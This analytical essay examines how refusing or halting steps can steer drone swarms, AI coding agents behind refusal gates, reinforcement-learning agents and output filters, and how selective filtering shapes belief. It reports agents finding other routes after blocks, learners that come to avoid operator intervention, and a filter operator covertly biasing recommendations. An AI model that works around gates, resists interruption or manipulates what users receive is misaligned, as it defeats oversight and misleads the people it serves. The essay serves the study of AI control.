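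When a swarm assigns work by auction, someone who can halt individual drones can influence which drone takes over a job. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight search drones that bid for sectors, with bids weighted by distance. When a drone failed, the others bid for its sectors. The swarm still completed 93% of its missions with a quarter of the drones degraded. Someone who wanted a particular drone to take over a sector could halt the drones likely to make better bids, though each halt would put more work up for auction.

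The timing of the halt also affects what work passes to the remaining units. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) gives four drones twenty tasks in an area 2.5 kilometres square and then destroys one. The lost drone's two unfinished tasks pass to drone 2, which has to reorder its own tasks to fit them in. If the drone had been lost earlier, it would have left more tasks to reassign, and they might have gone to a different drone.

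These studies simulate failures, and none tests someone halting drones on purpose. Their results apply to deliberate halts only if the swarm responds to both in the same way. That seems likely where the swarm treats a silent drone as failed. It is less certain where the control software records that an operator grounded the drone on purpose, because a designer could then make the swarm leave that drone's tasks undone.

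A repair rule may also prevent someone from steering a swarm by halting drones. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026), simulated drones form a picture in which some positions matter more than others. Survivors notice a loss only because they stop hearing that drone's claim to its position, and after a while they move to more important vacant positions. After a random half of the drones were lost, the survivors rebuilt 90% of the high-priority part of the picture in 96% of runs. Under methods without this rule, the picture was whatever the surviving half happened to form.

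If a drone swarm has no upgrades, someone who can halt individual drones can choose which parts of its picture remain. With upgrades, the surviving drones refill the important positions, so in the ideal case only the number of halts affects the picture. For twelve drones that can be halted separately, this would reduce the possible outcomes from 4,096 to thirteen. Someone halting drones could still shrink the picture to its most important parts, but could not remove an important part and keep a minor one.

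Not every swarm can recover when individual drones fail, and *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) calls this problem insufficiently addressed. It proposes a supervisor, in the control-theory sense, that guides a separated drone back to its group where possible. Such a supervisor could also undo the effect of a temporary stop by returning the halted drone to its formation.

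### Attrition, delay and not knowing where units are heading

A stopper may run out of units, act too late or halt the wrong ones. These problems affect the four ways of steering differently.

| Way of steering | Losing units | Acting late | Not knowing where units are heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who arrives | Serious unless halted units can start again | Serious once units reach unwanted places | Serious |
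| Holding units under a shared drive | None if the holds are reversible | Serious, because the drive changes direction | Less serious: the stopper needs each unit's position and the drive's direction |
| Silencing part of a vote | Small if the vote is close or units can follow in silence | Halts lose their effect as the group agrees | Serious, because the stopper must know the proposals |
| Triggering reassignment | Builds up with every halt | Changes which tasks pass to whom | The stopper needs the repair rule and the current tasks |

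Reassignment makes up for only part of the loss when units drop out. In *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026), four simulated drones collect readings from clusters of sensors, and one drone drops out halfway through. The other three take over its clusters, and no cluster goes too long without a visit. But the average age of the data rises from 2.93 to 3.82 time slots and later to 4.03. Someone who keeps redirecting drones by halting their neighbours will eventually have too few left to do the work. After the picture-forming swarm lost three-quarters of its drones, the survivors recovered in only 71% of runs, compared with 88% for a rival auction method.

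Delay weakens this kind of steering most when the units themselves keep changing course. Suppose the nine averaging drones each move halfway towards the group's average heading every time they exchange headings. After one exchange, halting the same three drones turns the group by 7.5 degrees instead of 15, and after two exchanges by 3.75. Once all the drones share the same heading, halting any of them doesn't change the group's course.

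For the laser-driven particle, delay multiplies the average speed towards the target by e<sup>−*τ*/*T*</sup>, where *τ* is the delay and *T* is the time over which the particle loses its heading through random turning. When *τ* equals *T*, 37% of the speed is left. Even without delay, the operator cannot hold the particle perfectly in place, because it drifts at random while the laser is off. A stronger push or a wider accepted angle reduces this problem but makes the particle overshoot.

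An operator who doesn't know where the drones are going has almost no power to choose which ones arrive. If the operator grounds nine of the twelve survey drones at random, the chance of leaving exactly the three bound for the harbour is one in 220. Imperfect knowledge helps a good deal. If the operator can judge with 80% accuracy whether each drone is bound for the harbour, and grounds those that seem to be going elsewhere, an average of 2.4 of the three harbour-bound drones and 1.8 of the other nine continue.

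An operator can sometimes tell where a unit is going from its track. *Delayed feedback control of active particles* (2018) proposes estimating a particle's heading from the difference between its current and earlier positions, so the operator does not need to see which way it faces. But the estimate is always slightly out of date, and a halted drone leaves no track, so the operator may have to let units run for a while to learn which ones to halt.

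### Missiles already in flight

The proposal to fit nuclear missiles with remote destruct receivers would have given someone the purest form of the power to choose which units arrive, because a destroyed missile cannot be relaunched and the others do not take over its target. Frankel considered that a country that believed it was under attack could launch a fraction of its land-based missiles and use the roughly twenty minutes of flight time to check whether the attack was real before deciding whether to destroy them. He acknowledged the objection that a president might "play chicken" with missiles he could still call off, but thought the history of the previous forty years made this unlikely.

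Both cases concern whether to go through with an attack. Frankel does not discuss an owner who launches at many targets and then chooses which missiles to let through. Such an owner would have more time to choose among the targets, but would lose the missiles it destroyed and face the other side's response to seeing the whole launch coming.

People who can destroy missiles but not launch them would gain more, because they otherwise have no say in the targets. Frankel's design would create such people, since he wanted launching and destroying to be separate functions at any level of command without authority to launch.

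Frankel's precaution of storing the destruct codes in separate places makes it hard to confine an attack to one target but does much less to prevent someone from sparing one. A spy with one field's codes could spare the targets of that field's missiles, if the spy knew which code belonged to which target. To confine the attack to a single target, the spy would need the codes for nearly every other missile in flight.

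The Strategic Air Command came closer to raising the possibility of selective use in its objections, but did not quite do so. Amida quotes General Power's warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. An insider who disabled only some missiles would be choosing targets, but Power described the danger as weapons failing to work. Frankel also judged stolen codes by how much of the force an enemy could disarm, not by which targets would be left.

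## How can refusing single steps steer an agent that works through many steps?

An AI agent usually responds to a refusal by proposing something else, so whoever refuses a step also influences the next one. Destroying a missile doesn't have this effect, because the missile can't pick another target.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that steers it by refusing single steps. A second model checks the riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the session continues after a block, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software hands over to the user, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro,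 Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

Users and administrators can add their own rules about what the second model should block. If an administrator blocks deployment to every cloud provider except one, an agent that has to deploy something and keeps looking for a way to do it will end up using that provider, even though the rule doesn't include an instruction to use it.

Explaining a refusal adds to the stopper's power. A bare "no" removes one option and leaves the agent to find another, but a stopper who says "No, ask the customer to confirm first" also directs the agent's next step, and so has a small amount of authority to retask it. Most commercial systems send some explanation, so their refusals do more than stop the agent.

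### How much a finer stop saves

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the agent is equally likely to propose the option the stopper wants or one it doesn't want. If the stopper can only accept or reject finished runs, all 20 steps have to come out right in the same run. The chance of that is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, so the stopper needs 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, runs on average.

If the stopper can refuse a step and let the agent try again, each step takes two proposals on average and the whole task takes 40. About 95% of the time, 51 proposals are enough.

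For *n* steps, each with a base rate of *p*, a stopper needs an average of (1/*p*)<sup>*n*</sup> runs if it rejects finished runs, or *n*/*p* proposals if it refuses single steps. Each added step multiplies the first number by 1/*p* but only adds 1/*p* to the second. As a middle option, a stopper might be able to reject a block of several steps and send the agent back to the start of that block.

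| What the stopper can reject | Average number of steps the agent proposes |
|---|---|
| A finished run of 20 steps | 20,971,520 |
| A run, at its first wrong step | 2,097,150 |
| A block of 10 steps | 20,480 |
| A block of 5 steps | 640 |
| A block of 2 steps | 80 |
| A single step | 40 |

Someone who watches a run and ends it at the first wrong step has the same information as someone who refuses single steps, but still needs about a million runs. Ending a run early only avoids the remaining steps of a run that has already failed. Refusing single steps does better almost entirely because it keeps nineteen correct steps when the twentieth is wrong.

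These numbers depend on several assumptions, including that the steps are independent. If the agent instead decides at the start whether to do everything the stopper's way, half of the finished runs are right throughout, and a stopper who rejects only finished runs gets a right one after only two runs on average. Real tasks probably fall between these two cases. For example, an agent that has started a program in one language will write most of the later files in that language too.

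The calculation also assumes that the agent varies its proposals. If it repeats a refused proposal 90% of the time and otherwise draws afresh, the average rises from 2 proposals per step to 11, and the total from 40 to 220. An agent that always repeats a refused proposal never gets past its first refusal.

Retries also take time and money, and the system may limit them. With a base rate of one half, a step has a one in eight chance of producing three refusals in a row. Under a limit like Anthropic's, the stopper would get through all 20 steps without a handover only about 7% of the time. With a base rate of 90%, it would do so 98% of the time. Such a limit hardly affects small nudges, but it makes it harder to push the agent far from its usual behavior.

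Finally, the stopper has to judge every proposal correctly, and people who approve one command after another are bad at this. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

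If a stopper in the 20-step task refused wrong steps at the testers' rate, all 20 steps would come out right about four times in a million. With nobody stopping anything, it would happen about once in a million. At the automatic check's rate, it would happen 12% of the time. (The comparison is loose, because recognising a dangerous command is different from recognising a step that doesn't suit one's purposes, and Anthropic was testing its own product.)

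People refuse more often when the decision covers more than one step. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Part of the difference may be that most single commands are routine. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started carrying it out. Users who reject a plan will usually say what to change, so they are giving instructions as well as refusing.

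### How refusals alone can fix the order of two checks

The 20-step calculation assumes that the stopper knows which steps to refuse. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu work out which refusals get an agent through a task with the least trouble. They describe a loop between a language model and its harness, the software that carries out or refuses the model's requests. The harness keeps a record of past events, such as which tests have run, and of which approvals remain unused. The record changes when the harness admits a request, but a refusal leaves it unchanged and the model proposes again, which takes another call to the model. Meanwhile, events that the harness cannot refuse may occur, such as a test result or a human decision.

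Control theorists traditionally look for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. Gu and Zhu show that this supervisor can refuse an agent more often than a stricter one. In their example, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a room first. The room is safe, but inside it the agent tends to propose a dangerous step, which the supervisor has to refuse until the agent proposes leaving. Say the agent proposes entering half the time and, once inside, proposes the dangerous step 90% of the time. A supervisor that lets it enter makes 4.5 refusals per run on average, while one that never lets it enter averages one. As the probability of proposing the dangerous step approaches 100%, the ratio between these averages grows without limit.

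A supervisor minimises the cost by refusing a safe step whenever admitting it would lead to higher expected costs than refusing it. It therefore refuses steps that are harmless in themselves because of what they would lead to.

Their main example is an agent that releases software. It has to run some tests and a security scan, in either order, before a human reviews the release and the agent deploys it. If it runs the tests first, it tends to ask to deploy straight away, before running the scan. The harness refuses because nobody has approved the release, and the agent may well ask again. If it runs the scan first, it doesn't make these premature requests. The supervisor can prevent them by refusing to run the tests until the scan is done.

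Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would propose deployment too early. Let *h* be the probability that, after the tests, the agent next proposes a premature deployment instead of the scan. Before either check has run, the agent proposes the tests with probability 0.425, the scan with probability 0.425, and something the harness cannot use with probability 0.15. After the scan, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85.

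Now take the moment when the agent proposes the tests first. If the harness admits them, the scan will take another 1/(1 − *h*) proposals on average. If the harness refuses, the scan takes 1/0.425 more proposals, and the tests then take 1/0.85. Refusing is better if

1/(1 − *h*) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17

which is the case when *h* is above 43/60, or about 72%.

When *h* is 90%, premature requests cause 4.4 extra refusals per run if the supervisor leaves the order free, and 1.2 if it holds back the tests. When *h* is 98%, they cause 24.4 and 1.2. If the agent is equally likely to ask too early after either check, changing the order gains nothing, so the supervisor leaves it free.

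The supervisor can get the agent to run the scan first without telling it to. This takes only one extra counter, which the scan raises by one and the tests lower by one. The supervisor refuses the tests while the counter is at zero. Someone who wanted the scan first for an unrelated reason could use the same counter, whatever the value of *h*. A supervisor able to give commands could get the same result with a single instruction, while one who can only refuse needs about 1.2 refusals on average.

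### Why a safe deployment needs a late refusable step

In the same release example, an incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and no release may go live during a freeze. Gu and Zhu first considered a design in which the deployment machinery automatically finishes a rollout once the agent has started it. The supervisor can refuse the start but not the completion, so if an incident occurs in between, the release goes live during a freeze.

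This violates the controllability condition, because two unpreventable events in a row lead out of the safe behaviour. Every safe supervisor must therefore refuse to start any rollout. In Gu and Zhu's model, which has 30 reachable states, the supervised agent reaches 20, and the release is not live in any of them. The supervisor must also block the human approval, because an approval that can never be used would leave the run stuck. If the supervisor cannot block the reviewer or the verdict on the checks either, no supervisor can both keep the system safe and guarantee that a run can always finish.

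A small design change solves the problem. The rollout now goes to a staging area, and a separate step publishes it. If a freeze begins while the release is there, the supervisor refuses that step until the freeze ends. The model then has 32 states, two of them forbidden, and the agent can reach all the other 30, including those in which the release is live.

Gu and Zhu also analyzed the first design under the mistaken assumption that the supervisor could refuse the completion. They then found that the design could deploy safely, provided that a freeze could end and the agent could abandon a rollout. A stopper who overestimates which steps they can refuse may think they have power that they lack.

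A stopper who wants to steer also gains an extra option from the publishing step. In the first design, the last decision comes before the rollout starts, whereas the second lets the stopper wait until the agent has done all of the work and then decide whether the release should appear. The mechanism doesn't restrict refusals to times when there is a freeze.

The safety results hold for any sequence of proposals, but the results about the number of refusals assume a simplified agent that draws its next proposal from the same distribution after a refusal as before it. A language model may instead adapt, repeat itself or abandon the task. Gu and Zhu also assume that the agent cannot see which steps the harness would admit, because an agent that knew could choose among them.

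The supervisor also needs a good estimate of the agent's habits. Suppose the agent in the room example almost always proposes entering and, once inside, almost always leaves immediately. Letting it enter would take 2 calls to the model on average. A supervisor that mistakenly expected the agent to cause trouble inside would keep it out, which would take 100 calls on average.

They tested the harness with a script in place of a language model. The script proposed the steps of the workflow in order, sometimes jumping two steps ahead, and returned to the next correct step after each refusal. It finished every task, and the harness refused about 1.5 premature but otherwise legitimate steps per run. The result shows that the harness works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how a language model would handle refusals, because the script always recovered from them.

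### When a refusal changes what comes next

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses gates whose refusals change an agent's later behaviour. He describes two systems that behave identically until a step is blocked. If the first step is blocked, one system ends safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Ray proves that no statistical method can tell the two apart from unblocked runs alone, however many are collected.

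A stopper who wants to steer an agent can learn its base rates from records of its ordinary behaviour, but has to refuse some steps to learn how it reacts to refusals.

If the stopper does know the reactions, Ray's best rule is to block a proposal when

*λp* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ *Γ*

Here *p* is the probability that the proposal violates the policy, *w* is the cost of blocking a compliant proposal, and *λ* is the weight given to safety. *Γ* is the expected future cost after blocking the proposal minus the expected future cost after permitting it.

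If refusals had no influence on the future, *Γ* would be zero and the gate's decision would depend only on the current proposal. If *Γ* is negative enough, the gate blocks even a proposal that is certain to be compliant, because the agent will do better after a refusal. Ray derived the rule to trade safety against usefulness, but someone with other aims could use it with their own penalties. Like Gu and Zhu's threshold, the rule makes a refusal depend on what the agent is likely to do next.

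Memory helps such a gate considerably. In a two-step model of an agent that retries, with a permitted risk of 5%, a gate that used its full history of observations could keep the penalty for its interventions down to 0.55. The lowest penalty was 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

Ray also ran a small language-model agent through 949 test episodes, with and without a gate. A strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls, and the agent completed 24.3% of tasks.

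In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 had a harmful outcome only without the strict gate, and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the harm that occurred only with a gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did. Some of these cases may be due to chance if the agent's output varies from run to run, and this agent completed only a quarter of its tasks, so a stronger one might react differently. But the lighter gate's results suggest that refusing a few steps can cause harm about as often as it prevents it.

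### What agents do after a refusal

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts in *LEANGUARD*. They placed a rule checker between five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one condition, when the checker refused a call, the agent learned only that the call had not gone through. In another, the checker also identified the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

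When refusals came without hints, the agents often tried the same action again, making 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. With hints, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions.

Few of the refused actions later went ahead in an acceptable form. After a bare refusal, the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 5.5% of cases. With a hint, it did so in 9.1%. These rates are low partly because many of the actions could never have become acceptable. Some concerned orders that belonged to another customer, and others broke a rule that has no exceptions. Even so, refusing a step is not a reliable way to get it done properly, at least with models of this size.

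The refusals slightly reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 72.7% with no checker to 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. Only the decline with bare refusals was statistically significant.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. They ran it only after the tasks were over, so no agent received its corrections. A harness that carried out the corrected call itself would be inserting an action, as an edit automaton can, and would exceed stop authority.

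Agents may also give up after a refusal, which is sometimes what the stopper wants. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents on unanswerable questions with a search tool that could refuse. Three of the agents, two Qwen models and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, declined to answer 84% of the time, up from 24% with an ordinary search tool. The other three mostly answered anyway, and two of them, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, declined only 3% of the time.

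The researchers also tested a written instruction in the prompt, with the ordinary search tool, which allows a direct comparison between refusing and commanding. For the first three agents, the instruction raised the rate of declining only to 32%, far less than the refusal did. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction had more effect than the refusal, but it still raised the rate only to 17%. Refusing a tool call does little to steer an agent that can answer without the tool.

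An agent cannot react to a refusal it hasn't noticed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 70 of 86 refused bookings read as completed work. When the agent received a notice of the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 refused bookings did, and the success rate stayed the same.

The same researchers tested a gate that misjudged which steps were due. It refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. The agent scored 0.55, below the 0.63 it reached with no gate.

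Other stop signals leave the step possible and rely on the agent to hold back. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents by asking them to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access but still let them log in. Claude Code agents declined even when their instructions said the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more weight. Anyone able to post such a notice could steer an agent this obedient without any technical means of blocking it.

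Companies that sell coding agents describe a more flexible response. Anthropic reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar mode, reports that the agent continues in a narrower way in most blocked cases, and that the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Compared with the Qwen results, these companies' accounts of their own products are much closer to the picture of an agent that varies its proposals, perhaps because the models are stronger or because the refusals come with explanations.

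When a stopper blocks one way of reaching a result, some agents find another. A stopper who can recognise only the obvious way may therefore change how the agent reaches the result without changing the result itself.

Mistaken refusals also steer the agent. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' traffic, the automatic check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors are independent, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. Each one makes the agent try again and may lead it to take a different approach that nobody chose.

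### Agents that learn from interruptions

The agents described so far may react to a refusal during a run, but their training does not continue while they work. If an agent is still being trained as it works, a refusal may change what it tends to do long afterwards.

Researchers first studied this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. If an agent earns nothing after someone switches it off and expects to earn more by continuing, it has a reason to prevent being switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits Orseau and Armstrong (2016) with posing the general problem of safe interruptibility, which is how to design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

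*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a more exact definition and extends the problem to several agents learning together. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions while it learns, it ends up with behaviour that would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted again. The interruptions must leave the agent enough freedom to learn, so they cannot be constant at first, although they may become nearly certain later.

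Orseau and Armstrong found that the answer depends on the learning rule. Take a delivery robot that can choose a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 6. An operator turns it back halfway along the short route every second time, and it then earns nothing. A method called Q-learning values the halfway point by the best action available there:

reward + *γ* max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(next state, *a*)

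where *Q* is the estimated value of an action and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Ignoring the discount, the robot still values the short route at 10 and keeps choosing it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed:

reward + *γ* *Q*(next state, action taken)

Half of those actions were the operator's, so the robot learns a value of about 5 and switches to the long route.

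Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough. Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded behaviour more likely, are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

The operator has to keep interrupting the first robot because it never stops preferring the short route. The second robot eventually takes the long route without being interrupted, and may continue to do so after the operator leaves. The operator has changed the second robot's preferences just by stopping it. Designers who want to give the operator only the power to stop a robot therefore have a reason to prefer the first kind of learner.

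Learning can also work against the operator. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents whose supervisor may replace a chosen action with another. Some common learning algorithms produce agents that ignore the replacements, while others produce agents that try, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that reduce their reward. These latter agents may learn to do what the supervisor prefers or to keep the supervisor from intervening. Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can choose an algorithm that prevents agents from learning to block intervention.

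This work dealt with much simpler agents than today's language models, but developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are not safely interruptible by default. Training can affect how such a model responds to a refusal. The sixth agent in *Search Engines Never Say No*, Search-R1, had been rewarded in training for exactly matching the right answer and never for answering "unknown". When the search tool refused, it gave a wrong answer in 94% of cases and admitted that it did not know in fewer than 1%.

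Developers could also train a model on runs in which someone had refused certain steps, much as they can train one on outputs that a filter has let through. If the model then proposed permitted steps more often, even someone who could reject only finished runs could steer it effectively. In the 20-step task, if the chance that a proposed step is permitted rose from 50% to 90%, someone who refuses single steps would need an average of 22 proposals instead of 40. Someone who can reject only finished runs would need an average of eight runs instead of about a million.

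## What can a filter over AI outputs make people receive and believe?

Unlike training a model on permitted outputs, a filter can change what people receive without changing the model. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the filter checks the model's draft and either delivers or discards it. If it discards the draft, the model can write another, and the user sees only the one the filter delivers.

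Coding agents often adapt to a refusal because the software notifies them of it. But a filter can discard a draft without leaving a trace in the conversation, so the model writes the next one under the same conditions. The retries are then independent, which makes it possible to calculate how far a filter can change the mix of answers.

### Turning the model's answers into a different mix

The method comes from statistics, where it is called rejection sampling. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability with which the filter's operator wants users to receive it. The operator needs a number *M* that the ratio *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) never exceeds, whatever the answer. When the model writes a draft *y*, the filter delivers it with probability

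*q*(*y*)/(*M* *p*(*y*))

and otherwise discards it and waits for another.

The probability that a given draft is *y* and gets through is then *p*(*y*) × *q*(*y*)/(*M* *p*(*y*)), or *q*(*y*)/*M*. Since *M* is the same for every answer, users receive the answers in exactly the proportions the operator wanted. One draft in *M* gets through, so each delivered answer takes *M* drafts on average.

Suppose a travel assistant recommends a certain hotel in 2% of its answers, and an operator wants the hotel in half of them. Then *q*/*p* is 0.5/0.02, or 25, for answers that recommend the hotel and about 0.51 for all others, so *M* is 25. The filter delivers every draft that recommends the hotel and one in 49 of the rest. Out of 2,500 drafts, it delivers the 50 that recommend the hotel and 50 of the other 2,450. If the operator wants the hotel in every answer, *M* rises to 50.

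Keeping the hotel out of every delivered answer takes only 1.02 drafts per answer on average. As with the drones and the harbour, excluding something rare takes far fewer attempts than requiring it.

The operator can still deliver only answers that the model produces. If the model never recommends the hotel, *p* is zero and no value of *M* is large enough. If the model recommends it once in a million drafts, the operator needs 500,000 drafts per delivery to get the hotel into half of the answers.

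The filter also has to recognise the answers it should let through. Suppose the operator wants every answer to recommend the hotel, but only 20 of 1,000 drafts do. A filter that passes 95% of those drafts and mistakenly passes 5% of the others lets through 19 that recommend the hotel and 49 that don't, so only 28% of the delivered answers recommend it. When the wanted answer is rare, even a small error rate can let through more unwanted answers than wanted ones.

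If the model doesn't retry, users whose answers are blocked get nothing. The filter can still put the hotel in half of the delivered answers, but 2,400 out of 2,500 users would get no answer. In general, a filter that multiplies an answer's share by *c* without retries can let through answers to at most one request in *c*. Even doubling the hotel's share, from 2% to 4%, would leave at least half of all requests unanswered, which users would notice immediately.

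### Delivering the best of several drafts

A filter that rejects drafts until the right one appears may keep a user waiting for a long time. Many systems therefore use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes a fixed number of drafts, *n*, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one.

Researchers measure how far such a filter moves the model's output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each delivered answer, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then average over everything delivered. The result is zero if the filter changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-*n* the divergence is at most

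log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues refuted that with a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-*n* can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts the model writes. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, as is usually the case with long answers. If no output has a probability above *δ*, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)*δ*. With 16 drafts and a largest probability of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats.

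Beirami and colleagues also analysed a filter that retries until a draft reaches a set score. If a share *w* of drafts reaches it, the filter needs 1/*w* drafts on average and the divergence is log(1/*w*). When one draft in sixteen passes, the filter uses 16 drafts on average and moves the output by 2.77 nats, while best-of-16 moves it by at most 1.84. Best-of-16 moves it less because it returns its best draft even when all 16 fall short of the score.

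The hotel example shows the same difference. The hotel appears in at least one of 16 drafts 28% of the time, so best-of-16 can raise its share to 28%. To reach half, the operator needs 35 drafts per answer with best-of-*n*, compared with an average of 25 with rejection sampling. Best-of-*n* can never make the hotel certain or multiply any answer's share by more than *n*, because the wanted answer has to appear among the *n* drafts.

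Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help a company's risk managers ensure that a filtered model stays close to one they consider safe. But an average over all prompts can hide a large change on a single subject. Best-of-16 shifts the hotel answers by about 0.5 nats. If one prompt in a thousand asks about hotels and the filter doesn't affect the others, the average shift is 0.0005 nats, even though the hotel's share has risen fourteenfold.

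### Masking single tokens

The finest-grained filter acts on individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible choice. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a checker can mask each token that would make a valid answer impossible. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. This gives the same result as rejecting single tokens and having the model redraw until it picks an allowed one, but without the delay.

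Developers use masking to make outputs follow a formal grammar, for example so that a program can read them. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) runs almost as fast as ordinary generation, though developers must first prepare it for each grammar and vocabulary.

Masking can distort the mix of answers, and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar allows only 0s after an initial 0, which leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. A filter that checked whole strings would deliver each one time in 17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, because a valid string can start that way, and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

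The distortion grows with the length of the string. With twenty digits, there are 524,289 valid strings, but the all-0 string still makes up half of what masking delivers. A filter that checks whole strings would need 524,288 drafts per delivery to produce this mix, whereas masking needs one. Masking saves drafts for the same reason that refusing an agent's single steps does, but here whoever wrote the grammar may never have intended to favour that string.

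To avoid the distortion, the software would have to weight each permitted token by the total probability of the valid answers that could follow it. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this calculation generally impractical and instead trains the model, with the grammar enforced, to produce whole outputs that score well.

A mask can also change the substance of answers without this kind of distortion. Asked whether a plan is legal, a model might start with "It depends" 90% of the time, "Yes" 7% and "No" 3%. If a form accepts only answers that start with "Yes" or "No", 70% of users will read that the plan is legal and the rest that it is not. The filter removes the model's usual answer and most of the doubt that users would otherwise have seen.

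Unlike a filter over finished drafts, masking requires the operator to have both access to the model's token probabilities and a checker that can tell from an unfinished sentence whether an acceptable ending exists. Such a check is feasible for a grammar but much harder for a rule about meaning, such as "do not criticise the hotel".

### What a selection of true reports does to a belief

A filter that controls what people receive can also partly control what they believe, even if everything it delivers is true. Suppose five reports support the claim that a new medicine works and five oppose it, and each report is 1.5 times as likely if the side it favours is right than if that side is wrong. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim and reads all ten stays at 50%, because the reports cancel out.

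If the filter passes the five favourable reports and one unfavourable one, the odds become 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 5 to 1, because each favourable report multiplies them by 1.5 and the unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. A reader who suspects nothing moves from 50% to about 84%. Withholding the last unfavourable report as well would raise this to 88%, but five reports that all agreed might look suspicious.

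The effect of small selections on belief adds up over time. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that sees two relevant facts in each round of a conversation and mentions one. In its simulations, each fact is 1.5 times as likely if the claim it supports is true as if that claim is false. If an operator with the fixed aim of promoting a false claim always passed on a supporting fact when there was one, 64% of the messages would support the claim. A reader who took the messages for a fair sample would need an average of 43 to become 99% sure of it.

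### Readers who know how the filter works

These readers all take what they see at face value. A reader who knows that there were ten reports, and that the filter passes every favourable report but only one unfavourable one, can work out from the five favourable reports that the other five were unfavourable, and so stays at 50%.

| What the filter passes from the ten reports | Belief of a reader who suspects nothing | Belief of a reader who knows the rule and the number of reports |
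|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50% | 50% |
| Every favourable report and one unfavourable one | 84% | 50% |
| Every favourable report and nothing else | 88% | 50% |
| One favourable report, if there is one | 60% | 50.1% |

The last row is close to a case that Milgrom (1981) analysed. As *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a sender sees *N* pieces of evidence and can show up to *K* of them to a receiver. In one equilibrium, the sender shows the *K* most favourable pieces and the receiver discounts them accordingly. An informed reader learns almost nothing from one favourable report out of ten, because ten reports would nearly always include at least one. But if no favourable report appeared, this reader's belief would drop to under 2%.

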